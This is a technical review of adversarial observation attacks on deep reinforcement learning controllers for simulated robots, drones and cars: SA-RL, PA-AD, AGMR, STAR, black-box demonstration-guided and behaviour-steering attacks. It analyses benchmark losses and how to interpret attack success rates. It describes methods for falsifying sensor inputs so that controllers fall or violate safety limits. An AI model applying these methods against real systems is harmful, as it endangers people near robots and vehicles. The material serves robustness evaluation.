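PA-AD's director outputs one number per action dimension, while SA-RL's adversary outputs one per observation coordinate. That means 8 numbers instead of 111 on Ant, and 6 instead of 17 on HalfCheetah. Both receive the full state, but PA-AD has a much smaller output space to explore. Its exploration is also more informative. Early in training, SA-RL's outputs resemble random noise, and on Ant the effects of noise in 111 coordinates largely cancel out, so the adversary learns little about which perturbations do harm. Even an untrained director picks target actions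 that can differ greatly from the agent's normal ones, and the gradient search then looks for a perturbation within the budget that brings the agent's action as close to the target as possible.

The difference is clearest on Atari games, where the observation is an image. Sun and colleagues attacked agents trained with DQN, an algorithm for discrete actions, and trained both adversaries for the same number of steps. On Pong, the agent scored 21 without an attack, 20 under SA-RL and −21, the lowest possible score, under PA-AD. On RoadRunner, SA-RL lowered the score from 46,278 to 43,615, and PA-AD lowered it to 0.

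In the table above, PA-AD did much more damage than SA-RL on Hopper, where observations have only 11 coordinates, but less on HalfCheetah, so observation size does not fully explain the gap between the attacks. Both attacks would reach the same worst case with perfect training and a perfect gradient search, so these differences come from how well each attack was trained or how well the gradient search worked.

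PA-AD needs white-box access to the agent's actor, but not to its critics. Its gradient search is vulnerable to the same saturation problem as other gradient attacks on SAC. SA-RL avoids this problem because it never differentiates through the agent. An evaluator with full access to a SAC agent therefore has good reason to run both attacks.

### Giving up damage now for a fall later

The attacker's MDP rewards the adversary for any reward the agent loses later, so a good adversary will choose a perturbation that does no immediate harm if it leads the agent to a worse state. Sun and colleagues contrast a short-sighted adversary, which only keeps the agent from taking its best next action, with one that leads the agent step by step into a trap.

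An adversary usually traps a walking robot by making it fall. Suppose a walker earns 4 points per step and has 500 steps left. One attack disturbs its gait and reduces its reward by 1 point per step, for a total loss of 500. Another hides a growing tilt of the torso. The robot loses no reward for 20 steps, but then it falls and the episode ends, so it misses 4 points for each of the remaining 480 steps, or 1,920 in total. An adversary that compared the attacks over only the first 20 steps would prefer the attack on the gait.

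The minQ attack can miss this plan because its critic estimates returns for a walker that sees its true posture at the next step and corrects it. A learned adversary trains on episodes in which the attack continues.

An adversary's discount factor determines how far ahead it plans. With γ = 0.99, the adversary in this example prefers the fall only if it can cause it within about 136 steps. But benchmarks report total return, and by that measure the fall does more damage as long as it happens within 375 steps. If the fall would take 200 steps, an adversary that solved its discounted problem perfectly would choose the weaker attack.

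A fall is also not always the worst outcome for the agent, because ending the episode stops it from earning or losing any more reward. If the attacker can make the reward at each step negative, it does better by keeping the robot upright and running backwards. Ant's return of −2,580 under PA-AD is only possible if the episodes last long enough for negative rewards to build up.

### Concentrating the perturbation on chosen coordinates

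AGMR, from Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, combines a gradient attack with a learned adversary. The gradient of a one-step loss sets the sign of each coordinate's perturbation, and a network trained by reinforcement learning decides which coordinates matter most. The false observation is

ŝ = s + ε · [βM + (1 − β)(1 − M)] · sign(∇L)

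M is 1 for the coordinates the network marks as critical and 0 for the rest, so critical coordinates move by βε and the others by (1 − β)ε. AGMR sets β automatically from the relative size of the gradients in the two groups. The published description says β approaches 1 when the critical coordinates dominate, but the published formula applies a sigmoid to a ratio between 0 and 1. This keeps β between 0.5 and 0.73, so every coordinate moves by between 27 and 73 percent of ε.

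Under an L∞ budget, reducing the perturbation in one coordinate does not free up any budget for another. If AGMR outperforms an attack that moves every coordinate by the full ε, some of those movements must have failed to help the attack or even helped the robot. AGMR also cannot reverse a sign that the gradient gets wrong, so even perfect training would not guarantee an optimal adversary.

*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents STAR, which uses the same kind of mask and adds two terms to the adversary's objective. These terms penalise randomness in the adversary's perturbations and in the agent's resulting actions, and are intended to spread the agent over a wider range of states, including vulnerable ones. The paper supports this design with two theorems about when an attack succeeds, but both rely on summing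 the difference between two probability distributions over all actions, which always gives zero. As published, one theorem's condition holds for every attack and the other's holds only for attacks that leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, so the support for STAR comes from its experiments.

Both attacks targeted PPO agents, not SAC agents, on simulated four-legged robots with 34 observation coordinates and 12 actions. The table compares the robots' mean rewards.

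| Attack | Robot and terrain | ε | No attack | Strongest gradient attack | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGMR | ANYmal, flat | 0.125 | 0.975 | 0.777 | 0.623 |
| AGMR | ANYmal, hills | 0.125 | 0.920 | 0.769 | 0.698 |
| AGMR | ANYmal, obstacles | 0.125 | 0.881 | 0.588 | 0.486 |
| STAR | Aliengo | 0.025 | 0.941 | 0.674 | 0.622 |
| STAR | ANYmal | 0.1 | 1.141 | 0.782 | 0.714 |

AGMR has the lowest reward on every terrain, but each figure averages only ten episodes that varied widely. Its lead over the strongest gradient attack is at most about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The evidence for STAR is better. With 20 episodes per attack, its lead is about 2 standard errors on Aliengo and 4 on ANYmal. STAR lowered the reward by 34 percent on Aliengo and 37 percent on ANYmal. (The paper gives 45 percent for ANYmal, but that figure divides by Aliengo's clean reward.)

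STAR concentrated its perturbations on the body's orientation and the front legs. The perturbations grew and shrank in a regular rhythm that may follow the robot's stride. The experiments compared AGMR and STAR only with random noise and gradient attacks, so it is unclear whether either is stronger than SA-RL or PA-AD.

### PPO or SAC as the attacker's own algorithm

An attacker can train an adversary with any reinforcement learning algorithm, regardless of which one trained the agent. The optimal adversary is the same whichever algorithm the attacker uses, but whether PPO or SAC comes closer to it may depend on the task.

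SAC's main advantage is that it reuses old experience. AGMR and STAR use on-policy training because outdated records were expected to mislead the adversary, though this was not tested when they were developed. Against a fixed agent, however, an old record still correctly describes how the agent and the simulator respond to a perturbation, even if it comes from a state that the current adversary rarely visits. Old records do become wrong when the agent is also learning, as it is when it trains against a learned adversary.

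SAC's entropy bonus could weaken an adversary trained with it. If an agent responds almost linearly to small changes in its observations, the most damaging L∞ perturbation moves every coordinate to its limit. A PPO adversary can reach these limits easily because its outputs may overshoot before they are clipped, whereas SAC rewards its adversary for spreading out its outputs. With the default target entropy, the spread in each coordinate is comparable to that of a uniform distribution over 18 percent of the permitted range. The adversary can use its mean output at test time, but it learned that output while random variation obscured the effect of each perturbation. An attacker can reduce this problem by lowering the target entropy.

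SAC also has to learn a harder function than PPO does. Its critic estimates the value of each combination of state and perturbation, so an SA-RL adversary trained with SAC on Ant needs a critic with 222 inputs. PPO estimates only the value of each state, which takes 111 inputs. If the SAC adversary output a target action instead, as in PA-AD, its critic would need only 119 inputs.

These differences could favour either algorithm. The experiments on SA-RL, PA-AD, AGMR and STAR all trained the adversary on-policy, so they cannot show whether a SAC-trained adversary would have done more damage to the same agents. An agent that withstands a PPO-trained adversary may still be vulnerable to a SAC-trained one, and vice versa.

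### Attacking from recordings alone

SA-RL does not need access to the agent's internals, but it does need to train against the agent. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs neither. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of normal, safe behaviour and its own copy of the task environment, and it never tests a perturbation on the controller before the attack begins.

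From these, the attacker trains three networks:

- a dynamics model f, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and action;
- a surrogate policy π̃, which stands in for the unknown controller;
- a constraint score c, which is low for situations typical of the recordings and high for those typical of the surrogate.

The score serves as a rough measure of danger, although the attacker never sees a label for what is actually unsafe. The attacker trains the surrogate by reinforcement learning, but there is no learned adversary. Instead, 25 gradient steps at each time step look for the perturbation δ that maximises

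c( f(o, π̃(o + δ)) )

This attack resembles minQ, but it uses the surrogate in place of the agent's actor, and the dynamics model and constraint score in place of the agent's critic. As in minQ, only the policy receives the false observation. The attack optimizes only one step ahead, so it cannot plan a fall as SA-RL can.

The attacker tries to make the controller break safety rules, such as staying under a speed limit or inside a corridor. Four of the five simulated agents that Fan and colleagues attacked were PPO-Lagrangian agents, which learn to earn reward while keeping safety violations below a set limit. The fifth drove a car in the MetaDrive simulator. Fan and colleagues do not name its training algorithm, and they do not identify any victim as a SAC agent.

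At the largest budget tested on each task, the average safety cost per episode rose from 0.1 to 257 on CarRun, a simulated driving task, and from 0 to 256 on DroneRun, a flying task. Both tasks last 300 steps, with a maximum cost of 1 per step. The attack caused more violations than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. In 7 of those 12, it also beat attacks that had access to the victim's critics. Random noise caused more violations in the other three combinations, which were CarRun at the smallest budget and DroneRun at the two smaller ones.

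Fan and colleagues also attacked controllers using recordings of other, independently trained controllers. Across 11 pairs, the median safety cost was 1.03 times what the target's own recordings produced. Keeping a controller's recordings secret therefore offers little protection if an attacker can get recordings of another safe controller for the same task.

The attack also worked on a small wheeled robot that a PPO-Lagrangian controller drove around an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, none of 5 with random noise and none of 20 without an attack. The attacker altered the compressed camera data and motion readings inside the robot's software, so the test does not show that someone could cause the same failures by placing objects in front of the camera.

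An attack can make an agent less safe without lowering its return. On DroneRun, a larger attack budget increased the safety cost from 9 to 256 but also raised the drone's average return under attack from 829 to 964. An adversary trained on the negative of the agent's reward, −r, would not be rewarded for causing violations like these. An attacker can target them by replacing −r in its MDP with the safety cost. Other rewards can steer the agent towards a behaviour the attacker has chosen.

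## How much return does an undefended soft actor-critic agent lose?

In the benchmark by Nakanishi and colleagues, the strongest attacks remove nearly all of an undefended SAC agent's return on three of the four standard robot tasks. On the fourth, Hopper, they remove about 7 percent, but an earlier test on Hopper produced a very different result at the same nominal attack budget.

### How the benchmark works

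For each task, Nakanishi and colleagues trained eight agents with different random seeds and attacked only the median one, because attacking all eight would have taken too much computing time. Each attack ran for twenty episodes. The results cover nine attacks: uniform noise, MAD, minQ, the V-based equivalent of minQ, Robust Sarsa, and two versions each of the learned attacks SA-RL and PA-AD, one trained with PPO and one with SAC. Each agent faced eight of these, since minQ applies only to SAC agents and the V-based attack only to PPO agents. An agent's worst score is its lowest mean return across the eight attacks.

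Nakanishi and colleagues searched harder for some adversaries than for others. They did about seventy training runs with different seeds and settings to find strong PPO-trained adversaries, but four per attack, with fixed settings, for SAC-trained ones. In both cases they kept the result worst for the agent. Every agent faced the same number of attempts, so the benchmark compares agents more fairly than it compares attacks.

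They picked the median agent before attacking it, so its robustness may not be typical. The reported standard deviations measure variation between that one agent's episodes, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

### Losses on the four tasks

| Task | No attack | Uniform noise | Strongest gradient attack | Worst score | Attack that gave the worst score | Return lost |
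|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 | 6,411 | 3,288 (MAD) | −51 | SA-RL, trained with SAC | 100% |
| Hopper | 3,199 | 3,213 | 3,194 (MAD) | 2,979 | SA-RL, trained with SAC | 7% |
| Walker2d | 5,866 | 5,601 | 2,732 (Robust Sarsa) | 337 | PA-AD, trained with SAC | 94% |
| Ant | 6,583 | 996 | −106 (Robust Sarsa) | −1,953 | SA-RL, trained with SAC | 130% |

The loss on Ant exceeds 100 percent because the return can be negative. An ant that stood still with its motors off would receive about 1 point per step for staying upright, so under the strongest attack the trained controller scored lower than it would have by doing nothing.

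Noise alone removed 85 percent of the return on Ant and 42 percent on HalfCheetah, but only 5 percent on Walker2d and nothing on Hopper. Ant and HalfCheetah have a budget of 0.15, two to three times the budgets of the other two tasks, so the difference may be due as much to the budget as to the robot. Either way, the Ant agent would fail with sensors this noisy, even without an adversary.

Gradient attacks reduced return much less than learned adversaries did on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The HalfCheetah agent kept 30 percent of its return under gradient attacks but none under SA-RL, so an evaluation that used only gradient attacks would have overstated its robustness.

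In the table, SAC-trained adversaries produced the lowest scores for all four SAC agents and for three of the four undefended PPO agents, despite far fewer training runs than PPO-trained adversaries. Against the best PPO-trained adversary, the SAC agents scored 936 on HalfCheetah, 3,034 on Hopper, 1,911 on Walker2d and −725 on Ant. SAC-trained adversaries achieved their results despite the entropy bonus, which could in theory weaken them.

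On Ant, SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD with either training algorithm, despite PA-AD's smaller output. With SAC, the return was −1,953 under SA-RL and −1,047 under PA-AD. With PPO, it was −725 under SA-RL and −7 under PA-AD. Saturated torques may have misdirected PA-AD's gradient search, though Nakanishi and colleagues did not test this.

### Why the Walker2d returns vary so much

Without an attack, the Walker2d agent's return has a standard deviation of only 47. Under Robust Sarsa, the mean is 2,732 and the standard deviation 2,710. If returns lie between 0 and 5,900 and average 2,732, the largest possible standard deviation is

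√(2,732 × 3,168) ≈ 2,942

and this occurs only if every episode ends at one extreme or the other. The reported value is 92 percent of that maximum, so most episodes must have ended near an extreme. The figures would fit nine episodes in which the robot walked almost normally and earned about 5,700, and eleven in which it fell early and earned about 300. The mean of 2,732 would then describe none of them.

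Uniform noise produces the same pattern on a smaller scale. The mean return of 5,601 and standard deviation of 1,086 are consistent with nineteen normal episodes returning about 5,850 each and one early fall returning about 870. At this budget, noise rarely makes the robot fall, but when it does, the robot loses most of the episode's return.

Such variation makes means over only twenty episodes imprecise. The standard error under Robust Sarsa is about 600 points, so its result is not clearly different from the 1,911 under PPO-trained SA-RL. Reporting the lowest of several attempts also biases the score downward. If four equally strong adversaries each had a standard error of 560, the lowest of their means would fall about 580 points below the true value on average.

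The worst score on Walker2d is much more reliable. Under SAC-trained PA-AD, the standard deviation across twenty episodes was only 567. One normal episode would have raised it to about 1,200, so the robot must have failed in all twenty.

Some of the variation in returns on Ant is not caused by attacks. The clean return of 6,583 has a standard deviation of 1,852, which would be consistent with the agent failing in two of twenty episodes even with accurate observations.

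### Why SAC and PPO have no single ranking

Nakanishi and colleagues put undefended PPO agents through the same benchmark.

| Task | PPO, no attack | PPO, uniform noise | PPO, worst score | Return lost by PPO | Return lost by SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,917 | 5,674 | −128 | 102% | 100% |
| Hopper | 3,018 | 3,122 | 871 | 71% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 3,895 | 3,953 | 540 | 86% | 94% |
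| Ant | 5,628 | 5,586 | −404 | 107% | 130% |

SAC did far better on Hopper, and PPO did better on Ant. On HalfCheetah, both agents ended with almost no return. PPO's worst score on Walker2d was 203 points higher than SAC's, which is less than the standard error of that difference (about 300).

The ranking also depends on the measure of robustness. On HalfCheetah, PPO ranks as more robust by points lost (6,045, against 11,036 for SAC), but SAC lost more only because it started with a higher return. Under uniform noise on the same task, SAC lost 42 percent of its return and PPO lost 4 percent, yet SAC still scored higher. Someone choosing a controller for a robot with noisy sensors might care most about the return that remains, while the percentage lost might matter more for studying how much a network's output changes with its input.

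The contrast is clearest on Ant, where noise reduced PPO's return by less than 1 percent and SAC's by 85 percent. SAC's higher clean returns may come from faster gaits that need more precise timing, which would make small errors more harmful, but the benchmark does not separate gait speed from sensitivity to noise.

The agents differ in more than the learning algorithm. The PPO agents trained for at least three times as many steps. Nakanishi and colleagues used PPO versions with a memory of past observations wherever the published code offered one, but their SAC agents had no memory. Each attack used the agent's own normalisation statistics, so the same ε could allow errors of different physical sizes. With only one agent per algorithm and task, an unusually robust or fragile training run could reverse a comparison.

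Both algorithms faced the same four learned attacks, and a learned attack produced the worst score for every undefended agent. The differences in worst score are therefore not due to the missing minQ attack.

### Two Hopper agents at the same nominal budget

A 2020 study by the group that introduced the SA-MDP also tested attacks on SAC agents, on three of the same tasks, and reported median results from 11 training runs. The table compares those results with the 2025 benchmark. Learned adversaries such as SA-RL came after the 2020 study, so the table gives the 2025 results both without and with them.

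| Task | 2020: no attack | 2020: strongest attack | 2025: no attack | 2025: strongest attack that was not learned | 2025: worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (ε = 0.075) | 3,494 | 808 | 3,199 | 3,194 | 2,979 |
| Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | 4,371 | 1,725 | 5,866 | 2,732 | 337 |
| Ant (ε = 0.2 in 2020, 0.15 in 2025) | 5,236 | −212 | 6,583 | −106 | −1,953 |

The two sets of results broadly agree on Walker2d and Ant when the learned adversaries are excluded. On Hopper, however, the 2020 agent lost 77 percent of its return, while the 2025 agent lost 7 percent to a much larger set of attacks.

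Weaker attacks in 2025 are an unlikely explanation. Nakanishi and colleagues tuned Robust Sarsa over several training runs and added four learned attacks. They left out only one attack from the 2020 paper's standard set, a combination of Robust Sarsa and MAD. Zhang and colleagues found that this combination lowered a PPO agent's return on Hopper to 734, barely below the 779 under Robust Sarsa alone.

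A difference in training is a more plausible explanation. Nakanishi and colleagues found that SAC's default target entropy of −3 made the Hopper agent's scores swing sharply during training, so they raised it to 0.2 for this task only. The change makes each torque about as random as a uniform draw from 53 percent of its range, up from 18 percent. An agent that had to keep hopping while its torques varied that much would have practised recovering from torque errors, which false observations also cause. The effect on robustness is still a hypothesis, because the 2020 figures were published without a target entropy and Nakanishi and colleagues did not attack a Hopper agent trained at −3.

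Normalisation could also contribute. If both groups scaled ε by each agent's states, an ε of 0.075 may have allowed physical errors of different sizes for the two Hopper agents. The 2020 SAC figures came without normalisation statistics, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The two groups may also have chosen different kinds of median agent. For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues picked the agent with the median return under the strongest attack, so its robustness was typical. Nakanishi and colleagues picked their median agent before any attack. If robustness on Hopper varies widely between training runs, their agent may have been unusually robust.

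The 7 percent loss comes from a single agent, so it can't be generalized to SAC on Hopper until someone attacks several agents trained at both entropy settings.

### A lunar lander and a highway car

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, tested SAC outside the walking tasks. One agent lands a spacecraft (LunarLander, 8 observation coordinates) and the other drives a car in traffic (highway-v0, 25 coordinates). They used five L2 budgets from 0 to 0.05 and ran 120 episodes at each. Their score is the average return over this range of budgets divided by the clean return, so a score of 1 means no loss. JSMA, the third attack in the table, changes only the two most influential coordinates at each step of its search.

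| Task | Best average return in training | FGSM | PGD, ten steps | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 286.0 | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| highway-v0 | 163.5 | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

The score averages over small budgets as well as large ones, so it understates the loss at the largest budget, 0.05. If the lander's return under PGD fell in a straight line as the budget grew, a score of 0.590 would mean that only 18 percent of the return remained at 0.05. FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, reduced the same agent's return by just 3 percent on average, so a test with FGSM alone would have made the agent look almost immune.

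Mohan and colleagues describe highway-v0 as largely robust, but their attacks may have been too weak. An L2 budget of 0.05 spread evenly over 25 coordinates moves each one by 0.01. Mohan and colleagues say the attacks maximise the policy's "loss" but do not specify which loss they used for SAC. The car depends on its observations, since some filters meant to protect it cut its score to between 0.15 and 0.55. Larger budgets or an attack on the critic's estimate might therefore succeed.

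These scores are not comparable with the losses on the walking robots because the budgets use a different norm and different units. They still confirm that an agent can lose anywhere from none to most of its return, depending on the task and the attack.

### Does maximising entropy make an agent robust?

Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that SAC has some natural robustness because it maximises entropy. They cite Eysenbach and Levine, who showed in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) that entropy maximisation protects against certain changes to the rewards and the dynamics.

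The main idea is easiest to see for a single decision. Suppose an adversary may subtract an amount Δr(a) from the reward of each action a, but must pay the agent log ∫ e^Δr(a) da in return. For a given policy π, the adversary's best choice satisfies

min over Δr of { E[−Δr(a)] + log ∫ e^Δr(a) da } = H(π)

The minimum occurs at Δr(a) = log π(a), so the adversary subtracts the most reward from the actions that the policy chooses most often. The agent's worst-case reward is then E[r] + H(π), which is SAC's objective with a temperature of 1. This adversary can therefore do more harm to an agent that always repeats one action than to one that varies its actions.

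For changed dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine apply the same step to the action and the next state together. The resulting objective contains (1/T) log r instead of r, where T is the episode length, and also rewards randomness in the next state. Ordinary SAC maximises neither term, and log r is undefined for the negative rewards that HalfCheetah can produce. So even for changed dynamics, this bound does not directly cover the agents in the benchmark.

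*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) contains a broader result, but it concerns only rewards. For any set of possible reward functions, there is some other reward function for which entropy maximisation gives the best worst-case policy, π*. The proof sets this new reward to log π*(a|s), so the designer must solve the robust problem before writing down the reward. Maximising this reward plus entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from π*, so the agent reproduces π*.

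Neither result carries over directly to observations. An adversary who changes rewards or dynamics alters what follows an action, while the agent still chooses from π(a|s) at the true state. An observation attack changes the choice itself, to π(a|ŝ), and entropy places no direct limit on how far that choice can move. Before squashing, the entropy of a one-dimensional Gaussian policy is

H = ½ log(2πeσ²)

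which depends on the spread σ and not on the mean. A policy with mean 2x − y and one with mean 200x − 100y have the same entropy at the same σ, but a small error in x moves the second a hundred times as far.

The likeness that Nakanishi and colleagues see between false observations and altered dynamics is a reasonable intuition, but at least three obstacles stand between it and a guarantee:

- The false observations may not form a Markov process. Two different true states can produce the same observation and then lead to different outcomes.
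- The proof measures a disturbance by log ∫∫ e^Δr, which has no notion of distance between observations. An attack budget is a distance, so a small ε need not correspond to a small disturbance in the proof.
- The results apply to the random policy that SAC trains, not to the mean action that the agent usually takes at test time.

The benchmark gives the general claim little support. All four SAC agents trained with an entropy bonus, and three lost almost all their return. Nakanishi and colleagues count Walker2d among the tasks where SAC is strong, but this applies to their defended agents and to performance under noise, since the undefended agent's worst score on that task was 337. They also suggest that SAC can handle relatively small perturbations without a defence. Walker2d has the smallest perturbation budget of the four tasks.

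A rough comparison with DDPG, whose objective has no entropy bonus, supports the same conclusion. The researchers who attacked SAC in 2020 also attacked DDPG on the same tasks at the same budgets, again with 11 training runs. The DDPG figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Task | ε | DDPG, no attack | DDPG, strongest attack | Return lost by DDPG | Return lost by SAC in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
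| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 | 606 | 82% | 77% |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,870 | 790 | 58% | 61% |
| Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 | 142 | 90% | 104% |

The percentages are close, and SAC has no consistent advantage. But the two algorithms also differ in their critics and exploration, and SAC had much higher clean returns on Walker2d and Ant, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of entropy.

Nakanishi and colleagues suggest testing TD3, a successor to DDPG that has two critics like SAC but no entropy bonus. A more direct experiment would train SAC on one task at several target entropies and attack each agent the same way. Hopper would be a natural first task because the one undefended SAC agent that kept most of its return was trained there, with an unusually high target entropy.

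## What does a 100 percent attack success rate show, and what should be reported beside it?

An attack success rate is the share of attacked episodes that meet a stated criterion. It puts every task on the same scale, whereas a return of 900 may be good for one robot and terrible for another. But each experimenter chooses the criterion, so success may mean that the robot fell, that it lost a certain share of its return, or that it did something the attacker wanted.

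We have not confirmed that any published attack on a SAC agent reports a success rate of exactly 100 percent. The clearest 100 percent results in continuous control come from attacks on PPO agents, in which the attacker tried to make a robot arm carry out a particular task.

### Steering an agent to a chosen behaviour

Most observation attacks aim to minimise the agent's reward, but a behaviour-targeted attack aims to make the agent act like a target policy that the attacker has chosen. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, give the example of a self-driving car that an attacker slows down at one crossing to cause congestion, or steers towards a shop that pays for the visit. In either case, the car's reward might hardly change.

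RAT, an attack from December 2024, learns the target behaviour from human preferences. It simultaneously trains an intention policy that captures what the human wants, an adversary that perturbs the agent's observations, and a weighting function. Yamabe and colleagues point out that RAT needs white-box access to the agent and a lot of computation, because it runs three optimisations.

Their own method, the Behavior Imitation Attack (BIA), needs only recordings of the desired behaviour. Training repeats three steps:

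1. The adversary falsifies the observation, the agent acts on it, and the simulator advances.
2. A second network, the discriminator D(s,a), learns to estimate the probability that a state and action came from the attacked agent and not from the recordings.
3. The adversary receives the reward −log D(s,a), which is high when the discriminator mistakes the agent's behaviour for the recorded one.

As in SA-RL, the agent is part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker doesn't need gradients through the agent. In a variant of BIA, the discriminator compares pairs of successive states, so the attacker doesn't need to see the agent's actions either. Yamabe and colleagues call this "no-box" access, but the attacker must still run the agent on false observations throughout its own training.

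The tests used five pairs of opposite tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. For example, one attack tried to make a PPO agent that had learned to open a window close it instead. The L∞ budget was 0.3 on standardised observations, twice the largest budget in the walking benchmark. An attack succeeded if Meta-World's own test registered the attacker's task as complete. The table gives success rates over 50 episodes, in percent. At each step, targeted PGD searches for the perturbation that brings the agent's action closest to the target policy's. PA-AD and SA-RL are the learned attacks described earlier, trained here on the reward function of the attacker's task.

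| Task the attacker wants done | Targeted PGD | PA-AD | SA-RL | BIA | BIA, states only | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| window-close | 8 | 82 | 100 | 72 | 74 | 0 |
| window-open | 8 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| drawer-close | 68 | 68 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 22 |
| drawer-open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| faucet-close | 0 | 4 | 68 | 68 | 60 | 0 |
| faucet-open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| handle-press-side | 16 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
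| handle-pull-side | 6 | 70 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| door-lock | 4 | 4 | 46 | 50 | 42 | 0 |
| door-unlock | 0 | 62 | 68 | 64 | 62 | 0 |

SA-RL closed the window in all 50 episodes but opened it in only 3, so quoting either figure alone would badly misrepresent the attack. An average over tasks can also hide large differences. SA-RL and BIA both have an average success rate of 57.8 percent over the ten tasks, but their rates on window-close differ by 28 points.

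Yamabe and colleagues attribute the low success rates on window-open, drawer-open and door-lock to the distance between the agent's normal behaviour and the attacker's target behaviour. A perturbation can only elicit actions that the agent would take for some observation within the perturbation budget. If the agent never pulls when it observes something close to the current state, the attack cannot make it pull. A failed steering attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since the same agent might be easy to disrupt or to steer towards another behaviour.

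### The criterion can decide the rate

The undefended SAC agent for Hopper scored 3,199 ± 1 without an attack and 2,979 ± 1 under the strongest attack, over twenty episodes. Because the standard deviation is only 1, all twenty attacked returns must be within a few points of the mean, so every episode lost about 7 percent. The attack success rate is therefore 100 percent if any loss counts as success, but 0 percent if the agent must lose half its return.

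Other results depend much less on the threshold. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, the Walker2d agent either walked almost normally or fell early, and its figures are consistent with eleven falls in twenty episodes. If so, any threshold between about 3 and 94 percent of the clean return would give a success rate of 55 percent.

Nakanishi and colleagues published returns and not success rates, but for one SAC agent their figures are enough to derive a rate of 100 percent. Under the strongest attack on Walker2d, the agent lost more than half its clean return in all twenty episodes. A single episode at half the clean return, 2,933, would have raised the standard deviation to at least

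(2,933 − 337) / √19 ≈ 596

which is above the reported 567.

| SAC agent and attack | Any loss | At least 10% lost | At least half lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, SA-RL trained with SAC | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Walker2d, Robust Sarsa (fitted to the mean and spread) | 100% | 55% | 55% |
| Walker2d, PA-AD trained with SAC | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first column does not distinguish an attack that slightly slows the agent's hopping from one that always makes it fall. It is also unreliable when returns vary without an attack. If "any loss" means a return below the clean average, about half the episodes of an unattacked agent would typically count as successful attacks.

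Success rate and average reward can rank attacks differently, even when the success criterion is sensible. When the attacker wanted the robot arm to pull a handle, targeted PGD earned an average attacker's reward of 2,198 and PA-AD earned 2,065, but PGD completed the task in 6 percent of episodes and PA-AD in 70 percent. The attacker's reward presumably includes credit for partial progress. Yamabe and colleagues say that success rates and rewards follow the same trend, which is broadly true, but this task is an exception.

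A criterion based on lost return can also miss an attack. In another experiment, Yamabe and colleagues trained a PPO agent on HalfCheetah to earn only a moderate reward, as a designer might limit a vehicle's speed for safety. The attacker aimed to make the agent run faster. SA-RL raised the return from 2,178 to 4,023, more than the 3,688 of the fast policy that served as the target. Because the return rose, a loss criterion would give this attack a success rate of 0, even though the agent ran faster as the attacker intended.

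### Failures that would have happened anyway

The group that introduced the SA-MDP reported in 2020 how often simulated robots stayed upright over 50 episodes. A DDPG agent on Ant stayed upright in 56 percent of episodes without an attack and in none under attack. If a fall counts as success for the attack, the attack success rate is 100 percent. But the agent also fell in 44 percent of episodes without an attack, so the attack raised the failure rate by 56 percentage points.

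In a more extreme case, their PPO agent on Humanoid, a simulated human body, stayed upright in 2 percent of episodes without an attack and 0 percent with one. The attack success rate is again 100 percent, but chance could easily produce a difference of one episode in 50. Of the two 100 percent rates, only the one on Ant is evidence of a damaging attack.

Reporting the clean failure rate f₀ beside the attacked failure rate f₁ is therefore essential. A further step is to estimate how many otherwise successful episodes the attack spoiled:

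(f₁ − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

For the Ant agent this gives (1 − 0.44) / 0.56, or 100 percent. The formula assumes that an attack never makes an episode succeed that would otherwise have failed. Experimenters can check this by running each episode twice from the same starting state, with and without the attack, and counting the episodes in which only one of the two runs failed. The formula also gives 100 percent on Humanoid, but the denominator is a single episode, so the result means little unless the sample size is reported with it.

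Random noise is another baseline. In the Meta-World experiments, noise alone closed the drawer in 22 percent of episodes, so not all of the 100 percent success rate under SA-RL and BIA reflects skilful steering. Noise never closed the window, so the 100 percent there is more informative.

The clean baseline is how often the outcome that counts as a success for the attack occurs when the agent is not under attack. For steering attacks, that outcome is the agent completing the attacker's task, and for a walking agent, it is the robot falling or missing its target return. This baseline should be checked for SAC as well as DDPG, since the undefended SAC agent on Ant may have failed in two of its twenty clean episodes, which would have counted as successes for any attack.

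### How much twenty successes prove

Suppose the attack's true success rate is p and the episodes are independent. The probability of n successes in n episodes is pⁿ. The exact 95 percent confidence interval, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, puts its lower limit where this probability equals 2.5 percent:

p = 0.025^(1/n)

| Result | 95 percent lower limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 83% |
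| 50 of 50 | 93% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% |

Twenty successes in twenty episodes are thus compatible with an attack that fails one time in six. The difference between 83 and 100 percent hardly matters when judging whether an attack is dangerous, but it matters a great deal when comparing two attacks. On handle-press-side, SA-RL succeeded in 49 of 50 episodes and BIA in all 50, a difference too small to show which is stronger. On window-close, SA-RL succeeded in all 50 and BIA in 36, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

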